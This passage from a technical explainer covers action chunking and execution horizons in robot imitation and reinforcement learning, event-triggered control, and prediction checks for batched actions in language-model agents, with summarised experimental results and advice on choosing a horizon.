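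The curve compares different ways of running the same trained network, so better representations alone can't explain it. Zhang and colleagues' stability theorem supports the compounding-error explanation. Goyal considers that explanation incomplete because injected errors rarely shrank, either during a chunk or after replanning.

Developers also use chunks to keep a real robot moving while the policy computes. This benefit can't explain a rise measured in simulation, where computing takes no simulated time.

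### Demonstrators with and without memory

A person demonstrating a task remembers what they just did and knows what they intend to do next, but most chunking policies receive only the latest one or two camera frames. Researchers call a demonstrator Markovian if each action depends only on the current state, and non-Markovian if it also depends on the past.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether this difference produces the curve. In their main task, a simulated arm picks up a table leg, inserts it into a table top and screws it in. The policy received two frames and predicted 15 actions, at 10 actions per second. They trained it on 200 demonstrations from each of three experts:

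- A memoryless script chose its movements using only the current and previous states, so the policy could observe everything the script used.
- A second script added hidden memory. It shifted its waypoints by amounts chosen at the start, stayed in a stage for up to 16 extra steps, and repeated its alignment movements up to three times before picking up or inserting the leg.
- A human operated the arm by hand.

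Success peaked at an intermediate horizon when the robot learned from the human's demonstrations. With the memoryless script, success was highest when the robot executed one action at a time, and it declined almost steadily as the horizon grew. Adding the hidden memory to the script made success peak at an intermediate horizon again.

Zeng and colleagues found the same contrast between human and memoryless demonstrations in three other simulated tasks: inserting a gear, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and doing a series of kitchen chores. Those comparisons are weaker evidence because a human differs from a script in more than memory, and in the kitchen task, the policy that learned from the script also received a label giving the order of the chores. The furniture task is the best evidence because its two scripts differ only in the behaviour that the researchers added.

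A robot whose policy has no memory can pause for too long, and executing more of each plan makes this less likely. Suppose a demonstrator always pauses before closing the gripper on the tenth step, and the camera image doesn't change during the pause. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long the robot has waited. In the demonstrations, one in ten of these identical images comes just before the gripper closes, so a policy that replans at every step has a 1 in 10 chance of closing it each time. The chance that the robot is still waiting after 30 steps is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If the robot executes six actions from each plan, 60 per cent of these six-action chunks include the closing movement, and the chance that it is still waiting after five chunks, or 30 steps, falls to 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If it executes ten or more actions, every chunk includes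 the closing movement, so the robot never waits longer than the demonstrator did.

Real policies can get stuck more often than this, because a policy that repeats a movement once tends to keep repeating it. Zeng and colleagues saw robots hover over the table leg, repeatedly aligning with it without picking it up. In the kitchen, an arm approaching the light switch abruptly changed course for a knob and collided. Both were reasonable targets, but the policy had no record of which one it had been heading for.

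Executing many actions between observations causes its own kinds of failure. In the furniture task, the robot missed the socket or kept turning the screw while the table top slid away. Both failures became rare when the robot observed more often, even though nothing in the scene moved by itself.

### More data and expert corrections

If compounding error were the main reason for the peak, a policy trained on more situations should do better at short horizons. Zeng and colleagues trained policies for the furniture task on 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 scripted demonstrations. With only 100, even the policy trained on the memoryless script did best when the robot executed four actions at a time. From 200 upwards, more data improved the relative performance of short horizons only slightly.

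They also tried a version of DAgger, Ross and colleagues' method of training a policy on the situations it encounters when it runs. At each of five horizons, they ran the policy until it had failed 50 times. A person marked where each failure began, and the scripted expert took over from there. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data, retrained the policy and repeated the process twice. The preferred horizon became slightly shorter with the memoryless expert and didn't noticeably change with the other expert.

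This is weaker evidence against compounding error than it may seem, because the corrections from the expert with hidden memory contained more of the same pauses and repeated alignments. They could have reinforced the ambiguity while teaching the policy to recover, although they did fix ordinary mistakes such as missed insertions. Adding noise to the expert's movements during the demonstrations also did not clearly shift the curve, but Zeng and colleagues list flaws in that test that could have biased the result in either direction.

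In one counterexample, Zhang and colleagues found that longer horizons helped in the tool-hanging task even with a deterministic, memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the training set may have been too small. They also note that the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time, and that keeping only its successes could make the demonstrations depend on the past. They didn't test either explanation on that task.

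### Giving the policy a longer history

If the policy lacks information about the past, supplying it should help. This is the more convincing test because it changes only what the policy receives, not the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues increased the context length, the number of recent frames in each observation, from 2 to up to 20. With 200 human demonstrations of the furniture task, the best horizon was six actions for a policy with two frames and one or two actions for policies with 16 or 20. In the other simulated tasks, observing after every action was also best, or nearly best, when the context was long enough.

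Policies with long contexts need more training data, because any particular series of 20 frames is less likely to appear in it. With 200 demonstrations from the script with hidden memory, long-context policies still did poorly when the robot executed fewer than four actions from each planned sequence. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames, executed fewer than four actions and succeeded 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90.6 per cent for the best two-frame policy, which executed six actions.

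That lead is small. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points, and each is the best result from several horizons and saved versions of the policy. The experiment does establish that a policy can observe far more often without succeeding less often, if it remembers enough.

Zeng and colleagues then tried two delicate tasks with a real two-armed robot. In one, it had 30 seconds to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle into the cap. In the other, it had two minutes to slide a slip of paper into a plastic bag barely larger than the slip, without creasing it. They trained the policies on just over 500 demonstrations of each task and ran 20 trials for each combination. These are the success rates in per cent:

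| Frames in context | Pill, 2 actions | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Slip, 2 actions | Slip, 4 actions | Slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 8 | 90 | 80 | 60 | 85 | 70 | 55 |
| 12 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 65 | 65 |

With 20 trials, a single figure can easily be off by 20 percentage points, but the reversal between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. Across both tasks, a robot with two frames succeeded in 22 of 40 trials when it executed two actions and in 31 when it executed eight. With eight frames, it succeeded in 35 when it executed two actions and in 23 when it executed eight. The evidence that the best long-context policy beats the best short-context one is weaker, since the difference between 35 and 31 successes out of 40 could be due to chance.

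Giving the policy twelve frames of history worked no better than giving it eight, and a longer history sometimes made performance worse. In one simulator's version of the T-pushing task, success fell substantially as the history grew. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the plain images made unrelated situations look alike and that the policy learned misleading patterns from the extra frames.

### Choosing each action from an old observation

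A robot that executes a chunk of ten actions is acting on old information for nine of them. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* whether acting on old information might be what makes chunking useful. They compared chunking with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases the action at step *t* on the observation from step *t* − *d*. Any chunking policy can run this way. At each step, it predicts a chunk from the observation *d* steps ago, and the robot executes only the action meant for the current step.

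They tested both on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four harder tasks from Robomimic, with 200 each. All the policies in the table predicted 20 actions. The success rates are in per cent:

| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic: move a can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
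| Robomimic: fit a square nut | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic: two-arm transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic: hang up a tool | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, a policy with a delay of five steps, or a quarter of a second, did better than one that executed ten actions at a time. The delayed policy still decides at every step, so this result counts against one form of the compounding-error explanation, that chunks help by reducing the number of decisions.

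This result does not contradict the earlier example in which a robot overshot its path because its camera images were late. That robot treated an old image as current. A delayed policy has learned what demonstrators did *d* steps after such an image, so it already allows for the delay.

Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old observations help. One is that demonstrators act partly from memory. On held-out demonstrations from Libero-90, the policy predicted a person's action most accurately from the observation ten steps earlier, rather than the current one. For example, people opening a drawer paused at the handle before pulling. The current image doesn't show how long they have paused, but an image from ten steps earlier shows whether the hand was still approaching.

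The other reason is that an older observation comes from before the robot's latest mistakes, so it is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues proved a version of this for systems without randomness in which neither the dynamics nor the policy enlarges a difference in the state. In the worst case, the loss of a policy that uses the current state can grow in proportion to 2ᵀ over *T* steps. If the policy can predict *k* steps ahead equally well, the loss grows at most in proportion to

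(*k* + 1)^(*T*/*k*)

This limit is the same for chunks and a fixed delay. With 100 steps and *k* = 10, it is about 3 × 10¹⁰, while 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. These worst cases are far too pessimistic to predict a robot's success rate, but they show that a policy can limit compounding error without executing whole chunks.

They also tested consistency by having the policy generate a new chunk for every action, using the same observations as a robot executing chunks of ten. Consecutive actions therefore no longer came from one plan. Success on the Robomimic tasks was almost unchanged, and in the tool-hanging task it was 75.2 per cent both ways. Keeping to a single plan was therefore unnecessary in these tasks, though the policies rarely had two different plans to choose between. Consistency did matter when the robot took 50 to 60 actions per second instead of 15 to 20, probably because people don't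 change their minds that quickly.

Learning to predict chunks of actions improved the network's internal representations. A policy trained to predict 20 actions did better than one trained to predict a single action, even when both executed one action at a time. But a policy trained only for a delay of five steps did about as well as a chunking policy run with that delay, so better representations don't explain the success of longer horizons either.

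### Mixing observations of different ages

In Robomimic, a fixed delay recovered only part of the benefit of executing chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to implicit ensembling. An ensemble is a group of models that make the same prediction in different ways, so their errors partly cancel. A policy that predicts 20 actions at a time has learned 20 ways to predict each action, each from an observation of a different age. A robot executing chunks uses many of these ways in turn, while a robot with a fixed delay always uses the same one.

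To test this, they had the robot pick a random delay between zero and nine steps before every action. The results were close to those of chunking in all four Robomimic tasks. They then ran each method 50 times on each of three tasks with a real arm: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread out of a toaster and putting toy sushi in a cup. Fixed delays did better than acting on the latest available observation but generally worse than chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or better.

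The experiments clearly show that mixing predictions of different ages works better than using a single age in some tasks, but the reason is less clear. If the benefit came only from errors cancelling out, averaging the predictions should work at least as well as picking one at random. But in the tool-hanging task, averaging succeeded only 42.2 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for random delays. Random delays might also help by breaking a robot out of a repeated movement, because the policy sometimes acts on an image from before the repetition began.

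A real ensemble of five separately trained policies did even better. In the best arrangement for each task, it raised success from 75.2 to 87.6 per cent in tool hanging and from 12.6 to 41.5 per cent in transport. Some ensembles whose members used delayed observations and replanned at every step did nearly as well as ensembles that executed chunks. A developer with enough computing power may therefore gain more from extra policies than from a better horizon.

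### Where the two studies disagree

Both groups conclude that demonstrators' memory is part of the explanation and that a robot doesn't have to execute chunks to benefit from them, but they disagree about how important memory is. Zeng and colleagues consider it the main cause once there is a moderate amount of data. Lazzati and colleagues measured, for each Libero task, how much better an old observation predicted the demonstrator's actions than the current one did. If memory were the only cause, this difference should have correlated with how much chunks improved success, but the two were hardly correlated.

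However, that measure may miss some of memory's effect because it averages prediction errors over an entire demonstration. Errors during one short pause hardly change the average, even though getting stuck there makes the attempt fail.

The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement. Lazzati and colleagues found that the advantage of executing ten actions rather than one shrank as data increased, from 39 points with 10 demonstrations per Libero task to 31 points with 25 demonstrations and 20 points with 50. Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error mattered most when data was scarce, and they ran most of their experiments with at least 200 demonstrations of a single task.

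It may also explain why the studies recommend different remedies. Lazzati and colleagues report that policies with a full history usually perform very poorly in practice, and they prefer delays and ensembles. Zeng and colleagues made long histories work by using more data and, in several tasks, separate image encoders for recent and older frames. Neither group tested the other's remedy under its own conditions. A developer has more reason to try chunks or random delays with 50 demonstrations, and a longer history with 1,000.

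Editing the demonstrations may help as well. Lazzati and colleagues also tested π₀.₅, a large pretrained robot policy. On three sets of Libero tasks, it succeeded 91 to 97 per cent of the time when it replanned after every action, compared with 58 to 63 per cent for their own policy. They suspect this is partly because π₀.₅'s developers had removed pauses from its training data. They didn't test this separately, and the two policies differ in many other ways.

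### Robots that learn from rewards

Reinforcement learning uses chunks for another purpose. Many of its methods train a critic, a network that estimates the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. The critic learns from its own later estimates, so an error in one estimate spreads to earlier ones. If a reward arrives after 1,000 steps, information about it has to pass back through 1,000 estimates. A critic that evaluates chunks of *h* actions learns from the target

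*rₜ* + *γrₜ₊₁* + … + *γ*ʰ⁻¹*rₜ₊ₕ₋₁* + *γ*ʰ*V*(*sₜ₊ₕ*)

where *r* is the reward at each step, *V* is the estimated value of the state at the end of the chunk, and *γ* discounts later rewards, as before. With chunks of 25 actions, the information passes through only 40 estimates.

The critic can overestimate how often a chunk will succeed because it learns from recordings in which an operator could see the result of each step. Suppose a cup slides left or right equally often when a robot touches it. The operator sees which way it slides, follows it and always catches it. The sequence "touch the cup, then move left" appears only in recordings where the cup slid left, so the critic learns that this chunk always succeeds. A robot that commits to it before touching the cup will miss half the time.

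In *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, Li, Park and Levine (2025) state the condition that rules this out, called open-loop consistency. If the robot replays a chunk of actions from the data, starting from the same state and without observing, the distribution of states it reaches must differ from the distribution in the data by at most *εₕ*. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. In the cup example, success has a probability of 1 in the data and 0.5 under blind replay, so the distance is at least 0.5.

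The strong form of the condition applies to every chunk in the data. The weak form limits the difference only on average, so it allows a rare chunk whose recorded success was mostly luck, and the critic may then prefer that chunk to a reliable one. Li and colleagues proved that the weak form can't prevent a very poor policy. The strong form guarantees that the learned policy is nearly as good as the best policy that observes every step, provided the data includes the best chunks and the best policy's own behaviour meets the condition too. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy loses at most

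3*εₕ* × 1/(1 − *γ*) × 1/(1 − *γ*ʰ)

The guarantee is useful only when *εₕ* is very small. With *γ* = 0.999 and *h* = 25, as in many of the paper's experiments, the largest possible total reward is 1,000, and the limit exceeds that once *εₕ* is above 0.8 per cent. A slightly tighter version of the limit raises this threshold to about 1.7 per cent.

A robot can avoid the problem by learning from long chunks but executing only short ones. In the cup example, touching the cup is the right first action, and a robot that looks again before moving sideways can catch the cup every time. Li and colleagues proved that executing only the first action of a learned chunk can be nearly optimal even when executing the whole chunk is not. This requires that, within each source of data, the outcomes following a given first action have similar value. The operator's recordings meet this requirement because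 every touch ended with a catch.

Their method, Decoupled Q-Chunking, trains one critic on chunks of up to 25 actions. A second critic looks at only the first one or five actions and estimates how well they could turn out if a good continuation followed. An imitation policy proposes 32 short sequences, and the robot executes the one that the second critic rates highest before it observes again. They tested this on six difficult simulated tasks, with ten training runs for each setting. The column headings give the number of actions in the critic's chunk, followed by the number the robot executed, and the figures are success rates in per cent:

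| Task | 25 and 25 | 25 and 5 | 25 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrange three cubes | 21 | 98 | 76 | 47 |
| Arrange four cubes | 12 | 92 | 45 | 0 |
| Arrange eight cubes | 0 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk a humanoid through a maze | 0 | 51 | 92 | 0 |
| Solve a 20-button puzzle | 30 | 96 | 91 | 19 |
| Solve a 24-button puzzle | 37 | 68 | 83 | 19 |

The first and last columns show ordinary methods, in which the critic and the robot use the same chunk length. Learning with long chunks and acting with short ones was far better in every task. The best number of actions to execute was five for the cubes and one for the humanoid, perhaps because a walking robot has to correct its balance constantly.

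Most of the improvement came from training the policy to output short sequences. When Li and colleagues took a policy trained to output 25 actions and executed only the first five, success on four cubes rose from 12 to 27 per cent, while their full method reached 92 per cent. A chunked critic isn't always necessary. An ordinary critic that added up 25 recorded rewards before using its own estimate reached 95 per cent in the maze and 91 per cent on the 24-button puzzle, slightly better than the full method.

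### Choosing a fixed horizon

None of these studies provides a formula for the best execution horizon of an imitation policy, so a developer has to find it by experiment. The horizon doesn't affect training, so one training run is enough to compare different horizons.

1. **Set a limit in seconds.** A robot that takes 10 actions per second and executes eight of them can go 0.8 seconds without reacting. If its hand moves at 20 centimetres per second, it travels 16 centimetres in that time. The developer should rule out any horizon that would let the robot hit something or spill something before it looks again.
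2. **Predict further than the robot will need to execute.** If the best horizon turns out to equal the prediction horizon, the peak may lie beyond it, and the developer should train a policy that predicts more actions. Very long chunks are harder to predict, however, and Chen and colleagues mostly settled on predicting eight actions and executing four or eight.
3. **Choose a saved version of the policy for each horizon.** Zeng and colleagues found that short horizons usually worked best with versions from earlier in training. In the pill task, using the latest version of a long-context policy lowered success by as much as 40 per cent. They picked the five versions with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, and for the real robot they compared these in a few preliminary trials before the 20 that counted.
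4. **Try widely spaced horizons first.** Horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 are enough to show the shape of the curve. The robot should start from the same set of positions at each one. Telling a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 90 takes about 200 trials per horizon if the trials are independent, so 20 trials can reveal only large differences.
5. **Watch the failures.** If the robot hovers, repeats itself or switches between goals at short horizons, the policy probably lacks information about the past. The developer can then try four to eight frames of context, or remove needless pauses from the demonstrations, and run the comparison again. If it misses its target or fails to notice that an object has slipped at long horizons, it needs to look more often.
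6. **Confirm the choice with new trials.** The horizon that did best in the comparison will usually have been lucky as well as good. If several horizons are too close to separate, the shortest is the safer choice, as long as the policy can compute that quickly, because the robot will notice an unexpected event sooner.

The result applies only to the conditions of the test. A horizon of eight actions lasts 0.8 seconds at 10 actions per second but only 0.16 seconds at 50. In Zeng and colleagues' pill task, increasing the context from two frames to eight reduced the best horizon from eight actions to two. The developer should repeat the comparison after changing the control rate, the context length or the demonstrations.

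## Decide during execution whether to continue or look again

A robot with a fixed horizon observes equally often whether its hand is crossing an empty table or closing around a cup. An agent can instead vary the interval between observations during the task. Control engineers distinguish two ways of doing this.

In event-triggered control, a sensor that needs few resources runs all the time, and the controller acts only when a deviation passes a threshold. A nurse works this way when relying on a heart monitor that sounds an alarm if a patient's pulse leaves the normal range. In self-triggered control, the controller uses each observation to set the time of the next one, with no monitoring in between. A cook does this when checking a cake and deciding to look again in ten minutes.

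Suppose a robot's hand is 30 centimetres from a shelf and moves at most 2 centimetres per step. It can't reach the shelf in fewer than 15 steps, so a self-triggered robot can safely take 14 steps before it looks again. At 6 centimetres, it can take only two. If somebody pushes a trolley into the gap just after the robot looks, it won't detect the trolley until its next observation, whereas an event-triggered robot with a proximity sensor would stop.

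For a language-model agent, the sensor is software that inspects the result of each action, which takes much less compute than a model call. The model observes a result only if the software interrupts the batch.

### Correct at a threshold instead of on a schedule

In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson calculated how much a threshold can improve on a fixed interval. In the simplest case, a quantity drifts at random. For example, a robot's hand might move 1 millimetre left or right at each step, and a correction puts it back on its path.

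If the robot corrects every nine steps, the average squared deviation rises from 0 to 8 square millimetres between corrections, and its mean over the nine steps is 4.

Now suppose that the robot corrects whenever the hand is *n* millimetres from the path. The average squared deviation grows by 1 per step, so the hand takes *n*² steps on average to get there. With *n* = 3, that is nine steps, the same number as before. To find the average squared deviation along the way, we can follow the fourth power. From position *x*, the hand moves to *x* + 1 or *x* − 1 with equal probability, and the average of their fourth powers is *x*⁴ + 6*x*² + 1. The fourth power rises from 0 to *n*⁴ between corrections, so

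*n*⁴ = 6 × (expected sum of the squared deviations) + *n*²

Dividing the sum by the *n*² steps gives an average squared deviation of (*n*² − 1)/6. For *n* = 3 this is 1.33, exactly a third of the figure for the fixed interval. A fixed schedule does worse because it often corrects the hand when it is near the path and leaves it uncorrected when it has strayed.

We can also include the loss from each correction. If an observation and correction together lose 50 times as much as one step's drift, the best fixed interval is 10 steps, and the average loss is 9.5 times one step's drift per step. With a threshold of 4 millimetres, the robot corrects every 16 steps on average, and the average loss falls to 5.6. The threshold rule is therefore worthwhile only if checking the sensor adds less than 3.9 per step, which is about 8 per cent of the loss from an observation and correction.

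*On minimum-variance event-triggered control* extends the result to noisy sensors and limited corrections. It also proves that, for a single quantity that drifts this way, no other event-triggered controller that samples equally often does better. In a later version, *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, Åström and Bernhardsson (2002) claim the advantage only for "some simple systems", and in an extension to higher-order systems, the improvement is at most threefold. A real controller also needs a minimum time between corrections, so that it doesn't respond to every small fluctuation in the sensor reading near the threshold.

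A self-triggered rule would not help in this example. The hand is always on the path after a correction, so the controller would make the same forecast and choose the same interval every time. Such a rule helps only when risk varies between situations and the last observation shows how risky the current one is.

### Compare each result with a prediction

A deviation in millimetres is easy to measure, but a software agent needs some other way to tell that a batch has gone wrong. In *As Expected?*, Zhu and colleagues have the model predict what each action will do. Their method, expectation-observation consistency verification, has four steps:

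1. The model reads the task, the history and the latest observation, then writes up to five actions. Beside each one it writes a short prediction, such as "The oven is now closed."
2. The software executes the first action and receives the result.
3. The software compares the result with the prediction. If the result is text, a small program turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and they match if their similarity is above 0.6 (identical texts score 1). If the result is an image, a vision-language model judges whether it fits the prediction.
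4. If they match, the software executes the next action without asking the model for a new plan. If they don't, it discards the rest of the batch, and the model replans from the latest observation.

In one science task, GPT-5.5 planned to turn on a sink, dip a cup in it, add sugar, mix the contents and select the sugar water. But the sink held no liquid, so the cup stayed empty. Without the check, the agent added sugar to the cup anyway and tried to mix it, whereas the agent with the check stopped before adding the sugar and found another way to fill the cup.

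Zhu and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld describe a household and a set of science experiments in text, while EB-Habitat shows a household robot images. Rewards are out of 100, and token use is relative to an agent that acts one step at a time, with input and output tokens weighted by price:

| | ALFWorld reward | Tokens | ScienceWorld reward | Tokens | EB-Habitat reward | Tokens |
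|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 88.81 | 1.00 | 89.37 | 1.00 | 66.94 | 1.00 |
| Batches | 83.58 | 0.57 | 82.56 | 0.41 | 56.56 | 0.38 |
| Batches with checks | 88.56 | 0.65 | 88.87 | 0.69 | 67.77 | 0.71 |

The checks recovered nearly all of the reward that batching had lost. With them, the agent kept the largest share of batching's token saving in ALFWorld (four fifths) and less than half in EB-Habitat. Across 28 combinations of simulation, model and planning method, the average reward with checked batches differed from that of the step-by-step agent by only 0.05 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). The combinations share tasks and models, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed a larger difference on ScienceWorld, where it scored about 2 points lower with checked batches than it did one step at a time.

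The savings depend on how often the predictions come true. If each result matches with probability *r*, independently of the others, a batch of five checked actions executes on average

(1 − *r*⁵)/(1 − *r*)

of them, including the one that fails the check. In the text simulations, about 67 per cent of results matched, which gives 2.6 actions per model call. In EB-Habitat only 29 per cent matched, which gives 1.4. Real batches were longer because they also contained searches, which the software doesn't check.

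Searches need to be exempt from prediction, because an agent that opens a drawer to find out what is inside can't usefully predict the answer. When Zhu and colleagues made DeepSeek-V3.2 predict the results of its searches as well, its reward on ALFWorld stayed the same, but its use of weighted tokens rose from 2.45 million to 3.96 million, more than the 3.79 million it needed to act one step at a time. With searches exempt, an agent can run several in a row. One agent went to two drawers and opened both in a single call, saw a watch in the second, and took it in the next call. A step-by-step agent needed five calls for the same actions and used nearly twice as many tokens.

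The check can be wrong. Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of predictions and results from each simulation. The text comparison was almost always right. With images, the model judged 202 of 232 pairs correctly when the action had failed and left the scene unchanged, but only 44 of 68 when the action had succeeded and the model had to recognise what had changed. If the check reports a mismatch that isn't there, the agent makes an unnecessary model call. If it misses a real one, the batch keeps running until a later check fails.

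### Error messages and coded tests

Instead of checking predictions, a developer could stop the batch when an action reports an error. Zhu and colleagues tried this with one model in each text simulation. It recovered 1.5 of the 5.2 points lost by batching on ALFWorld, and 5.2 of the 10.5 points on ScienceWorld. Checking predictions recovered all of the loss on ALFWorld and nearly all on ScienceWorld, though it used more tokens. Stopping on errors misses actions that run without an error but don't do what the model intended, such as a click that opens the wrong customer's record.

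They also compared their method with AdaPlanner, an older system in which the model writes its plan as a program. The program contains assertions, lines of code that interrupt it if a stated condition is false. On ALFWorld, checked batches earned more reward and used fewer tokens. One difference is that an AdaPlanner assertion tests a subgoal, which may take several actions, so an error can persist until the end of the subgoal.

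This was a single comparison with one model, and code is the better check in many applications. If an agent types a postcode into a form, software can read the field and compare it with the intended value character by character. A comparison of meanings might pass a postcode with one wrong digit, because the two texts are so similar. Comparing meanings is more useful when a program can't read the result directly, or when the developer can't list the ways an action might go wrong in advance.

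### A correct prediction can belong to a wrong plan

The check compares the result with the model's own prediction, so it can't detect a mistake that affects both. Suppose the agent that updates customer addresses has skipped a line of its list. It predicts that customer 52 will have the address "14 Elm Road", which belongs to customer 53. It saves that address, and the update passes the check because the database shows what the agent predicted. Every later update is also wrong and passes for the same reason.

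Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't show that the strategy suits the task. To catch a skipped line, the software has to use the customer's number to look up the expected address in the original list, instead of taking it from the model's plan. Similarly, if the user asked for a table to be sorted by date and the agent misunderstands and sorts it by price, the screen will match the agent's prediction, and only a comparison with the request will reveal the error.

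A plan can still be right when the result of a step does not match the prediction. For example, a cookie banner that appears after a click may not match the prediction, but the rest of the batch would still work once the agent closed the banner.

A check that catches some errors at once also changes the best length of a batch, because only the errors it misses can run on. If it catches a share *d* of them, the square-root rule becomes

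*k* = √(2*c*/(*p*(1 − *d*)*D*))

For the address list with repairs at $0.05, the best batch size was six updates. If software immediately caught 80 per cent of the skipped lines, the best size would be 14, assuming the model finds the remaining errors when it looks after the batch finishes.

The check also comes after the action, so an irreversible action still needs an observation beforehand.

### Set a robot's horizon from its own predictions

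A robot may take 50 actions per second, too many for a large model to check each one. Most methods that vary a robot's execution horizon therefore choose it when the policy predicts a chunk, before the robot executes any of it. These self-triggered methods differ in how they judge which predicted actions to trust.

Adaptive Action Chunking (AAC) uses entropy, a measure of how widely a set of predictions is spread. In the version tested by Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, the policy predicts 20 chunks from the same observation. For each possible horizon *s*, the software averages the entropy of the first *s* actions and calls the result *Eₛ*. The robot stops at the *s* for which

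*Eₛ₊₁* − *Eₛ*

is largest, as long as it has moved at least a minimum amount. If the averages for one to five actions were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0, the robot would execute three actions, because the predictions start to disagree sharply at the fourth.

AutoHorizon, the method in *VLA Knows Its Limits*, needs only one chunk. It uses the policy's attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each piece of information when it computes an action. All the actions in a chunk drew on the image and the instruction in nearly the same way, so the later ones relied on parts of the image that might be out of date by the time the robot performed them. The actions also drew on one another, and for each action AutoHorizon calculates the average position in the chunk that it draws on. From one action to the next, this average moves later in the chunk until it levels off, and the robot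 stops executing the chunk at about that point.

A third signal is whether the policy makes the same prediction again. In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy samples eight chunks, and the software picks the most typical member of the largest group of similar ones. The policy then predicts each action in that chunk twice more, once holding fixed the actions that the samples agreed on most and once holding fixed all the earlier actions. The robot executes the chunk up to the first action that changes noticeably when predicted again.

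*ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the robot's recent movement. The method is designed to favour horizons whose actions stay stable while the policy generates them and continue smoothly from that movement. In 1,600 simulated runs with a fixed horizon of 50, robots failed 50.2 per cent of the time when both signals looked good and 97.4 per cent when both looked bad. Some of that difference may come from hard tasks, which could produce both bad signals and failures. Using the signals to set the horizon raised the success rate of the policy π₀.₅ by 6.8 percentage points across 50 simulated tasks.

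### How much these methods gain

AutoHorizon roughly matched a demanding baseline, the best fixed horizon, which developers have to find by trying many. With π₀.₅ predicting 50 actions at a time, AutoHorizon succeeded between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points more often than the best fixed horizon on four sets of Libero tasks. Random horizons did 7 to 14 points worse than AutoHorizon. The gain over the best fixed horizon is too small to establish that varying the horizon helped, but with AutoHorizon developers don't have to test dozens of horizons.

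Chen and colleagues' method mainly saved computation on Libero. π₀.₅ succeeded about 98 per cent of the time with or without it, but the method raised the number of actions executed per chunk from 6.3 to nearly 10. On four tasks with a real arm, the method averaged 84.6 per cent success, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best fixed horizon. Those averages correspond to 76 and 72 successes in 90 trials, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

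Agreement between samples can also be misleading. When the policy predicted 20 actions instead of 10, Chen and colleagues' method executed about 16 of them, and success on the four Libero sets fell from between 96 and 99 per cent to between 72 and 84 per cent. Executing all 20 was worse still. The policy evidently kept making the same predictions even where they led to failure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a consistently wrong prediction, because every test uses the same policy.

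Comparisons between these methods are also unreliable. Chen and colleagues and a later study both list AutoHorizon's success rates on Libero as 99.1, 99.2, 97.5 and 91.6 per cent, the same figures as in *VLA Knows Its Limits*. But they compare them with versions of π₀.₅ that did better on the hardest set even with a fixed horizon. AutoHorizon therefore appears to make the policy worse in those tables, but the main difference may be the policy it started with.

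### Learn when to stop

In the later study, *Continue or Replan?* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues argue that the timing of observations matters as well as their number. They ran a policy called LingBot-VLA on 50 simulated tasks and made it replan every 50 actions, except for the first chunk of actions, whose length they varied to shift all the later observations. The average success rate was 93.65 per cent with the best timing for each task and 82.50 per cent with the worst.

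Much of that gap could be luck, because it is the difference between the best and worst of 50 results. If each result came from 100 attempts and timing made no difference, the best and worst would still differ by about 15 points on a task with a true success rate of 88 per cent. The best timings were also spread evenly over the 50 possibilities. Chance would produce that spread, but it also fits Xu and colleagues' interpretation that critical moments come at different times in different tasks.

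Their learned policy provides better evidence. A small network attached to LingBot-VLA considers horizons of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50 actions, and gives a probability of continuing from each one to the next. With probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that the robot stops at the third horizon is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃)

If every probability were 0.9, the robot would execute all 50 actions 48 per cent of the time. The network makes all these "continue or replan" choices at once, before the robot moves, so it can't react to anything that happens during the chunk.

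The network trains with reinforcement learning, since nobody can label the right horizon for each chunk. A failed attempt earns a reward of 0 and a successful one earns 1. The reward for success is then adjusted for how often the robot replanned compared with a run at the fixed horizon. Replanning half as often raises it to 1.42, and replanning twice as often lowers it to 0.82. This discourages unnecessary observations, but any success still earns more than a failure.

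Across the 50 tasks, the network raised success from 89.88 to 93.94 per cent. Success rose by the same 4.06 points when the researchers varied the scenes in ways the network hadn't encountered in training. The robot replanned slightly more often but needed fewer actions, so the estimated time per task fell from 10.43 to 10.24 seconds. On a real robot, success rose from 74 to 92 per cent at grasping a bottle and from 44 to 84 per cent at hanging up a mug.

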